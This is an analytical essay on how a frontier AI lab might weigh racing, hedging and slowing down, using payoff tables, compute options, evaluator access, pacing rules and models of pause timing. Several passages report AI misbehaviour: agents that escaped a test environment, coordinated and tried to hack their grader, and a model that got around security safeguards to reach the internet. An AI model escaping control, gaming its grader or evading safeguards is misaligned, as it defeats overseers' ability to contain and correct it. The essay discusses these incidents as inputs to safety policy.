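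But a racing lab may also hurry its rivals. Let x be the number of percentage points that this adds to the risk under the fast strategy, and suppose the hedge adds half as much and the slow strategy nothing. The risks become

fast = 33 + x

hedge = 35 + x/2

slow = 39

The fast strategy is safest for the world if x is below 4, the hedge if x is between 4 and 8, and the slow strategy if x is above 8.

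| Risk added by racing | Fast strategy | Hedge | Slow strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 points** | 35% | 36% | 39% |
| **6 points** | 39% | 38% | 39% |
| **10 points** | 43% | 40% | 39% |

In the last row, the slow strategy is the safest for the public, but it leaves the lab with an influence of only 5 in the fast world. A lab that cared only about its influence would rank the strategies the same way in all three rows. If the lab is no more careful than its rivals, its being first makes nobody safer, so the slow strategy is the safest for the public whenever racing adds any risk.

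The chance of the fast world, p, matters much less to this comparison. If the lab's pace doesn't affect the risk of catastrophe in the slow world, changing p widens or narrows the gaps between the strategies but doesn't change their order. The lab's finance department would mainly want to know p, while the public would mainly want to know x and whether the lab is more careful than its rivals.

A frontier lab's choice of strategy can also change p. If the fast strategy raised the chance of the fast world from 50% to 60%, the lab's expected influence would rise from 40 to 44, because that strategy does better in the fast world. The public would face more risk, because the fast world is also the more dangerous one. A forecast that treats p as independent of the lab's choice would leave out these effects.

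Even a selfish lab should include catastrophe in its scores, since its influence would be worth nothing afterwards. With x at 6, a lab in the fast world has a 61% chance of surviving to use its influence under the fast and slow strategies, and a 62% chance under the hedge. Multiplying the scores by these chances gives about 37 for the fast strategy, 3 for the slow one and 28 for the hedge. The hedge is then best when p is between about 45% and 78%, instead of between 33% and 67%. A lab that takes the danger seriously should therefore be more confident that it is in the fast world before it races, although much of the danger would remain even if it didn't race.

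How much a lab's influence benefits the world also depends on how the lab uses it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will they need. The most ambitious relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. The next relies on the American government to secure one to three years. If governments do neither, a leading company can use its lead of two to nine months to work on alignment. If the company has little interest in alignment, a small team inside it has to reduce the risk with limited compute.

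By this ranking, a lab that helped to persuade a government could gain the world far more time than one that only led the race. That favours the slow strategy if it makes the lab more persuasive in Washington. But even four lab leaders together did not persuade Trump, who refused them in September 2026, and that is a reason for doubt. A leading lab that keeps racing instead of using its lead for safety can also score 60 for influence without giving the world an extra day.

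*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. A lab that adopted this goal would probably favour the hedge, since the other two strategies are hard to reverse if they fail.

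### Whether effort counts for more on short timelines

The tables so far give a point of influence the same value in every world. But a lab's work may do more good in some worlds than in others. If it does more good in a less likely world, that world might deserve more of the lab's attention. Forethought uses the term "leverage" for a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be right.

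The usual case for acting on short timelines is that if AGI arrives in 2028, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each of them will matter more. If it arrives in 2040, governments and many more researchers will probably be involved. A team that prepares for 2028 can also turn to later dates if AGI hasn't arrived by then, but it couldn't recover the lost time if it had prepared for 2040 and AGI came early.

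Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* quantifies this argument. It starts from an estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will occur, then multiplies the estimate for each period by how much difference one person's work could make.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2029** | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| **2029–2032** | 25% | 1 | 24% |
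| **2033–2036** | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| **After 2036** | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In the example, someone can take a policy job now or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. The degree scores 63 points to the immediate job's 60 without the leverage weights, but 61 to 87 with them. Multiplier says the weights may be totally wrong, however. If they were 1.5 and 2/3 instead of 3 and 1/3, the share before 2029 would fall from 44% to 24%, and the period after 2036 would become the most important.

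Forethought's January 2026 note argues that work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover would not obviously do more good if timelines are short. People doing this work would have more money, researchers and knowledge if they had until 2035. The note also estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, mainly because a very early takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. So reducing takeover risk by one percentage point on the later timeline would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the earlier one.

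The note still concludes that experienced people who can start work immediately probably have the most leverage on shorter timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because finding good uses for large sums takes time. People who want to improve the future in other ways should focus on even later ones. The estimates behind this are fragile. The note's two forecasters valued the 2027 future at 0.21 and 0.044 on the same scale, nearly a fivefold difference, although they agreed that 2035 was better. They also said they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day.

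*What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the field may be most neglected on short and very long timelines, because on medium ones it will have had time to grow. If so, the simple rule that earlier means more neglected would also fail.

A lab can include leverage in the payoff table by multiplying the scores in the fast world by w, the value of influence in that world relative to the slow one. The slow strategy and the hedge then tie when p/(1 − p) = 1/(2w), and the hedge and the fast strategy tie when p/(1 − p) = 2/w.

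| Value of influence in the fast world (w) | Slow strategy best below | Fast strategy best above |
|---|---|---|
| **2/3** | 43% | 75% |
| **1** | 33% | 67% |
| **2** | 20% | 50% |
| **3** | 14% | 40% |

A lab with a 50% estimate would choose the hedge in the first two rows and the fast strategy in the fourth. In the third, it would be indifferent between the two. People who agree on the forecast can therefore reach different decisions if they disagree about leverage.

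Today's leading labs have a good reason to choose a w above 1. As Forethought points out, other companies, a government project or China may have overtaken them by 2035, so their influence is most secure if AGI comes soon. But the argument from neglect applies to safety work, not to racing. Several rich companies are already trying to build AGI as quickly as possible, so one more adds little to the world's preparation for short timelines. There may be a shortage of frontier labs that spend their compute on safety.

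The argument from easy switching is also weaker for a lab than for a researcher. A researcher who prepared for 2028 can change projects in 2029, but a lab that prepared for the same date may owe money for compute until 2045. Compute is therefore easier to add later than to cut, but a lost lead in capability research may be hard to regain. A lab should consider each choice about pace separately when deciding which mistake it can undo.

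In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates when advanced AI might arrive instead of picking one. He recommends that governments and academics hedge by giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify. He worries that people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early date rather than hedging against one.

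Planning for every possible arrival date of transformative AI is hard for one person, and a young student and a senior official can sensibly prepare for different dates even if they share the same forecast. A large funder can support both kinds of preparation. Ord also thinks long projects are more worthwhile than they may seem. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

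A lab is large enough to spread some of its bets in this way. It can assign one group to the safety of next year's models and another to problems that may take a decade. But it can't develop its best model at two paces, and it either signs a contract for a data centre or doesn't. For these choices, the lab has to make a single decision based on the whole range of forecasts.

### The inputs that decide the answer

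The next table starts from even odds in the original two worlds and changes one input at a time until the hedge stops being the best choice.

| Input | Starting value | Hedge loses if it is | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of the fast world** | 50% | Below 33% or above 67% | Poorly, as forecasts differ by decades |
| **Fast strategy, fast world** | 60 | Above 75 | Very poorly, as it depends on whether leads compound |
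| **Fast strategy, slow world** | 20 | Above 35 | Somewhat, from labs' cash and contracts |
| **Slow strategy, fast world** | 5 | Above 25 | Poorly, as past recoveries came before AI did much of the research |
| **Slow strategy, slow world** | 70 | Above 90 | Poorly, with little sign that the public rewards a slower pace |
| **Hedge, fast world** | 45 | Below 30 | Very poorly until the lab specifies the hedge |
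| **Hedge, slow world** | 50 | Below 35 | Very poorly, for the same reason |

People argue about the probability more than any other input, and the methods for estimating it are weak. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters have no settled AGI forecasts to check their accuracy against. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Rewording a survey's definition of AGI can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he could not rule it out within nine months.

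The scores need as much scrutiny as the probability. The hedge still wins if any one score is off by almost 15 points, but two errors together can change the result. The 70 for the slow strategy in the slow world assumes that customers and voters reward restraint, and there is little evidence for that. The 20 for the fast strategy in that world assumes that overbuying cripples the lab, yet Anthropic could probably survive a plateau of nearly four years. If the right scores are 55 and 40, the fast strategy wins at even odds with 50 points, against 47.5 for the hedge and 30 for the slow strategy. The fast strategy and the hedge then also have the same largest regret, 15 points.

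*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends that planners generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that do well in almost all of them, partly by adapting as events unfold, rather than prepare extensively for the one to three most likely. A lab could apply this to its payoff table by varying all the scores and probabilities together and counting how often each strategy scores highest. The count would still depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so people who disagree about those inputs should each run the analysis with their own ranges.

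## Hedges a lab can build and what each costs

A hedge beat both bets in the payoff table only because it scored fairly well in both worlds. Whether a real hedge does so depends on what the lab changes. Labs tried enough hedges in 2026 for us to estimate some of the costs.

### Staying close behind the leader

A lab can aim to be a few months behind the best models, so that another company takes each new step first. It can't fall much further back if it wants to do useful safety research. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. A lab could lose that access by failing to find enough compute, botching a major pretraining run or missing a fundamental change in how people build models.

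A lab could save a lot of money by staying slightly behind the leader. If doubling compute moves a lab ahead by a little over three months, a lab that accepts a three-month gap needs only about half the leader's compute. The savings would help a lot if customers were slow to come. If progress is fast, the lab still has models worth studying and, according to Amodei, some influence to move rivals towards safer practices.

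Coming second on purpose is hard because a lab can see its rivals' products but not their best models. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A rival that thought it was two months behind Anthropic could have been four or five months behind. Training runs also turn out better or worse than planned, so the lab may find itself first or fourth. If leads compound, the gap will grow even if the lab makes no mistakes. This hedge also earns little goodwill, because a lab three months behind looks much like one that is racing.

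### Releasing late or to few users

A lab can also develop at full speed and limit who uses the result. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't offer it to everyone. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could then fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model proved AI had become a tool of strategic consequence.

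Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model's release, and it promised its partners up to $100 million in free use. The lost sales matter less when demand is strong, because chips that aren't serving customers can run research. In a slow market those chips might stand idle, and each month without a full release costs more. But a restricted release may also earn the most credit with the public when the market is slow and the public is hostile, since hacking was the danger most Americans rated as high. Restricting the release also keeps rivals from training on the model's outputs.

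A restricted release gives defenders a head start only until another lab sells something as good. Access can also leak, and Bloomberg reported within weeks that a few unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview. The chosen partners are mostly very large companies, while a small hospital or town council faces the same attackers without the same help.

METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were behind much of the company's recent acceleration. Holding back a release therefore protects the world from misuse by the lab's customers but does little about loss of control inside the lab. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, as even Freedom Bunker's hostile *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) acknowledges, but that pause also does little about the risk inside the lab.

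### Short delays and a wait before internal use

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He said he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow. The company also moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work, and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. (The number means little without knowing how serious the issues were.)

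Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed accidents. About 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and OpenAI then paused some training and its work on the next Astra model. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

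OpenAI's blog says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Critics reply that such short delays make no difference. We can test that claim against METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

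At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. If it stopped completely for six weeks of that year, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The real delay stopped only pretraining, so the loss is probably smaller. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial. Both he and the critics can be right, since six weeks is large compared with a lab's lead but small compared with a year of progress. This makes the delay an awkward hedge, because the lab gives up a good part of its lead while the world gains little beyond what the lab's staff fix in the meantime. In a slow market the lab loses less by delaying, but there is also less danger to reduce.

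Some critics see the delay as a publicity move. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, after an early rise of about 7%. The announcement came too late to raise the price of the shares Anthropic sold, and Amodei had called for a slowdown two months before the listing. Both facts count against the theory that he was trying to sell stock. But the delay isn't strong evidence of restraint either, because the owners were richer by the end of the day, even if the index funds did much of the buying.

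Anthropic's other new measure, which is easier to defend, is to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on future models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

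During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days loses

lost days = W × (1 − 1/s)

measured in days of research at the new speed.

| Gain in research speed from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
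| **50%** | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| **100%** | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The lab loses little by waiting when a model is a small improvement and more when it is a large one, which is when people most need time to study it. If AI progress is slow, the lab loses almost nothing. The wait fails if the lab decides too readily that a model doesn't advance the frontier, or uses an almost finished version before the wait begins. Two weeks may also be too short to find subtle problems.

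### Compute the lab can defer or resell

A lab can hedge against slow uptake by ordering a modest amount of compute outright and paying a supplier for the right to buy more later. The lab in the earlier example had to choose between $45 billion and $90 billion of compute. Suppose it orders the smaller amount and pays F billion dollars for the right to buy the other $45 billion at the same price. It then has 30 − F billion dollars left if demand is weak and 60 − F billion dollars left if demand is strong.

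If the chance of strong demand is q, the option beats the small order when q is above F/30 and beats the large order when q is below 1 − F/45. With a fee of $4.5 billion, a tenth of the price of the optional compute, the option is best when q is between 15% and 90%. A lab that is unsure about demand should therefore be willing to pay quite a lot for flexibility. The two limits meet when F is 18, so a fee above $18 billion is too much whatever the lab's forecast.

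Reselling idle chips has a similar effect. If the lab ordered $90 billion of compute and could resell the unused half at 50% of its cost, weak demand would leave it with $7.5 billion instead of a shortfall of $15 billion. The large order would then need only a 43% chance of strong demand to be worthwhile, instead of 60%.

The resale price would probably be lowest when the lab most needed to sell. SpaceX found a tenant for its spare chips because Anthropic was desperate for compute, but in a slump every lab would be looking for tenants at once. Anthropic can leave that contract at short notice, which protects it but moves the risk to SpaceX, and suppliers charge for that. Lenders also like to see a firm customer before they finance a data centre. If the supplier waits for the lab to decide before building, the option is worth little in a fast world, because the chips would arrive a year or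 two late.

### Opening the lab to outside evaluators

In September Amodei promised a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Giving independent evaluators access takes some staff time, and it risks leaking a trade secret or producing a finding that embarrasses the lab. If progress is fast, rivals can use evaluators to verify each other's pace, which makes it easier for them to slow down together. If the public turns hostile after somebody else's accident, the lab has an independent record to show. This hedge probably takes the least time and risk for what it could achieve, but so far labs have given evaluators less access than they promised.

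By mid-October six METR employees had offices, company laptops and access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

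A separate METR project shows how much redactions can matter. METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving and concluded that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details would help other labs go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

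That is a reasonable defence, and it exposes a real conflict, since the facts that prove a lab is speeding up can also tell its rivals how to do the same. The result is that the public has to trust METR. Still, METR published its conclusion two weeks before the share listing, and it was an uncomfortable one for a company whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. (Investors may have minded less.)

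OpenAI has been more restrictive. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They also have no access to Slack, where employees talk to each other.

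OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's September promise of employee-level access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI answers that the field has no settled norms for this kind of work and that this is only a first phase. Thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but calls the access "nothing like employee level", a description that is hard to dispute on the stated terms.

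Even with full access, a handful of people could not inspect everything at a lab. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. But METR reports that two people spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. One METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in the spring. Evaluators can help a lab fix specific faults long before they can vouch for the whole company.

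The remaining weakness is that labs choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back, so an evaluator that wants to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Working for a common rule

A lab that fears falling behind if it slows down alone can lobby for a rule that slows every lab. Lobbying costs little compared with a training run. The gain could be large if progress is fast, because in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter to a third of what a common rule would. If progress is slow, the rule matters less, and the lab's main expense is paperwork.

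Amodei's three-step plan in September went from embedded evaluators to limits agreed among democracies, and then to an agreement with China that left American export controls in place. Amodei followed this in November with five principles for an American law:

- Labs would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones.
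- Every frontier lab would have embedded evaluators.
- Labs would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Labs could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and labs to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly even if they obey the new law. Both are expensive for a lab to request, since it would have to comply with any stricter state laws and pay damages for careless harm.

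Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and society could raise those limits as safety improves. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a shared limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

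For setting thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of n points in a text, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower one. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but labs would have to test on the same secret text for a fair comparison. It also misses much of what reinforcement learning adds, so a lab could make a model far better at hacking without much change in its perplexity. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, which is a real concession because the figures show rivals how fast its models are improving.

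Amodei's waiting period slows each step but lets a leader stay ahead. OpenAI's ceiling on capability would make the leader stop until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough, and followers could catch up in the meantime. A lab in second place therefore has a selfish reason to prefer the ceiling.

The agreement labs have signed, the White House Accord of 29 September, is much weaker. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no supervising agency and doesn't name the auditors or specify what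 they must test. The most useful part may be a sentence, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, saying it could make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Without a law, labs that agree with each other to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. A court could treat their agreement as a deal between competitors to limit output or innovation. Holland & Knight warns that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chatbot subscribers who sued four labs in September built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The subscribers argue that rivals have no right to decide for themselves that competing is too dangerous, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI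 and Google made illegal deal*.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said labs could start work without one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs may have more room for joint safety work than this argument suggests.

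A lab runs fairly little legal risk if it slows down on its own, shares safety research, or lobbies for legislation. American courts generally protect lobbying, even when competitors do it together. A private agreement between labs to limit their pace is legally dangerous, which gives them another reason to seek a public rule. A public rule would also be easier for a court to enforce.

Critics may call any such rule regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that only incumbents can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have power over it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports a similar complaint from China Daily, which called the proposed arrangement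 a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The labs have partial answers. Anthropic's June proposal applied only to models above a compute threshold, which would spare most start-ups. It limited the government's power to four dangers and called for protection against political favouritism, so Amodei had at least considered the risk from officials. But he did not explain how that protection would work, and Le Pogam is right that much depends on it.

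Whom a waiting period helps also depends on how legislators word it. A rule that covers only models that advance the frontier slows the leader and lets followers catch up, while one that covers every large model protects whoever is ahead. A lab that wants people to believe it isn't trying to shut out competitors should support the first version, especially when it is the leader.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with domestic regulation than with an international agreement, which the group's earlier scenario *AI 2040* put first. The United States has enough of a lead over China to try this for a few months, but a national rule that lasted much longer would need some way to deal with Chinese progress.

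### Preparing to be behind

A lab can also plan for another project reaching AGI first. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

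In theory this is a good hedge for the world, because the leader gains compute, researchers and time for safety, and the follower keeps some influence over the result. But for the follower's shareholders it is close to conceding to a competitor, and if progress turns out to be slow, the lab will have given up a good business unnecessarily.

OpenAI has not said that any rival meets the condition, and it's unclear whether the company still considers itself bound. By Amodei's forecast in February, Anthropic might have had powerful AI within one to two years, which is roughly what the charter describes. But OpenAI could say that it was just as close, or that Anthropic was not "value-aligned", a term nobody has defined. A lab under pressure will be slow to decide that its main competitor qualifies. In November, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI wrote that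 it believes in an ecosystem where "many companies can succeed", which is very different from stepping aside for one of them.

A more credible version would name the judge in advance, such as a panel of evaluators, and specify what the lab would hand over. A lawyer would also need to review it, because an agreement between two competitors that one will leave the market raises an obvious antitrust problem.

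Publishing safety work is a less demanding hedge and is useful in every scenario. The lab gives up a little of its advantage, and if it falls far behind, it can't easily test its methods on the newest models.

Some marginal labs could become evaluators instead. Their staff know how to train large models, which few auditors do. But evaluation brings in much less money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly what Anthropic took in every nine or ten hours in the third quarter. An evaluator couldn't pay for a frontier lab's staff or data centres. A lab would also have to choose between evaluating and selling its own models, because doing both would be a conflict of interest. Selling safety tools may pay better. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion.

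### A portfolio for a lab three months behind

Suppose a lab is three months behind two labs tied for the lead. It expects next year's revenue to be either $45 billion or $90 billion, and the compute needed to support each dollar of revenue costs 60 cents. The lab might combine the hedges like this.

| Hedge | What the lab does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible compute** | Orders $27 billion and pays a tenth of the price for the right to $27 billion more | $2.7 billion |
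| **Restricted release** | Offers its strongest hacking abilities only to vetted customers | 5% of revenue |
| **Safety research** | Moves 10% of its capability compute to safety | About 15 days |
| **Wait before internal use** | Waits 14 days with each of three new models a year | About 7 days |
| **Evaluators** | Hosts ten, with the right to publish and to check its promises | About a week of staff time |
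| **Common rule** | Lobbies for a speed limit that binds the leaders first | Small |
| **Being behind** | Publishes its safety methods and drafts terms for assisting a leader | Small for now |

The cost of the safety research is based on the rough figure of a little over three months per doubling of compute. The cost of the waits rests on the assumption that each new model speeds up research by 20%. The lost sales and the evaluators' week are guesses.

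Altogether, the lab falls about a month further behind, from three months to four. By Gan's formula, its chance of the commercial prize falls from about 29% to 27%, or from 24% to 22% if a head start matters twice as much. The lab does not also postpone a training run, because it is already behind and a pause would hurt its own position more than it would help the leaders. It can still choose to pause later.

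The financial effect is larger. The next table shows how much revenue the lab has left after lost sales and compute costs, but before its other costs.

| | Revenue could reach $45 billion | Revenue could reach $90 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Small order, no other hedges** | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| **Large order, no other hedges** | $9 billion short | $36 billion |
| **Portfolio** | $13 billion | $29 billion |

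If the chance of strong demand is 50%, the portfolio averages about $21 billion, compared with $18 billion for the small order and $13.5 billion for the large one. It has the highest average of the three as long as that chance is between about 31% and 75%. The portfolio recovers the cost of its safety measures here only because the flexible compute saves so much.

If leads compound, a one-month delay could put the lab much more than a month behind, and the lab should cut safety compute last, because that is its reason for staying in the race. The portfolio also depends on the price of flexibility. At even odds, it beats the small order only if the option costs less than about $5.6 billion, or 21% of the price of the extra compute. If suppliers ask for more, the lab should order the small amount and accept that it may run short of compute.

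## When to slow down and what should trigger a change of pace

If a lab is three months ahead of its competitors and pauses for three months, it uses up its lead and has none left when a more dangerous model arrives. It therefore has to judge when a delay would improve safety the most. It should also decide in advance what would make it slow down or speed up, because its managers will have strong reasons to carry on as before when it needs to change pace.

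### Whether a pause can come too early

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted because the models were too weak to study. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 gave researchers far more to study. These agents acted as a group, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them.

One reply is that early delay also gives institutions time. Legislatures and courts take years to act, however capable the models are. California's law on frontier developers took effect almost three years after the 2023 letter, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. If every lab had stopped for six months in 2023 and not made up the time later, institutions would have had six more months to act before today's models arrived. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing, because that was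 as true in 2023 as it is now.

But institutions don't always use quiet years well. The labs' petition and the White House accord both followed the accidents of summer 2026 rather than a long period of calm. The argument also supports a rule for all labs much better than it supports one lab pausing alone, because if a single lab had stopped in 2023 while its rivals continued, legislators would have gained almost no extra time. An early pause that seems pointless afterwards can also make people less willing to support a later one.

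### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Delay can raise risk as well as lower it, because danger comes from two sources. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, since each month gives it another chance to escape control. Step hazard comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines them as

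hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

Suppose a model has a state hazard of 1% a month and the step to the next model adds 12%. A lab that takes six months to make the step faces a total hazard of 18%, while one that takes a year faces 24%. The slower lab is safer only if its extra safety research cuts that total by more than a quarter.

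Gan applies this to the scenario used in the racing model, a takeoff of 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieved nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute would stretch the takeoff to 30 months and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use models 21 months out of date would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay late, when the models are most dangerous. (Anthropic's 14-day wait works in a similar way but is far shorter.)

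The value of pausing for one more month is roughly

value = m × A − w

where A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of standing still for that month. At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of total hazard. Near the end, w is large and little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. Three quarters of the danger in this scenario falls in the last three months.

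| What happens during the pause | Pausing lowers risk only before |
|---|---|
| **Freed compute serves customers** | Month 14.8 |
| **Safety keeps its usual share of compute** | Month 15.9 |
| **Freed compute goes to safety research** | Month 16.7 |
| **Nobody learns anything, but compute keeps growing** | Month 12.8 |

The first three rows assume that the lab resumes at its old pace. The last row is for a 12-month pause, after which the lab has more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level. At the start of the takeoff, this pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything from it. The benefit could disappear if a rapid jump in capability is much more dangerous than a gradual one, which is the usual worry about letting unused compute pile up.

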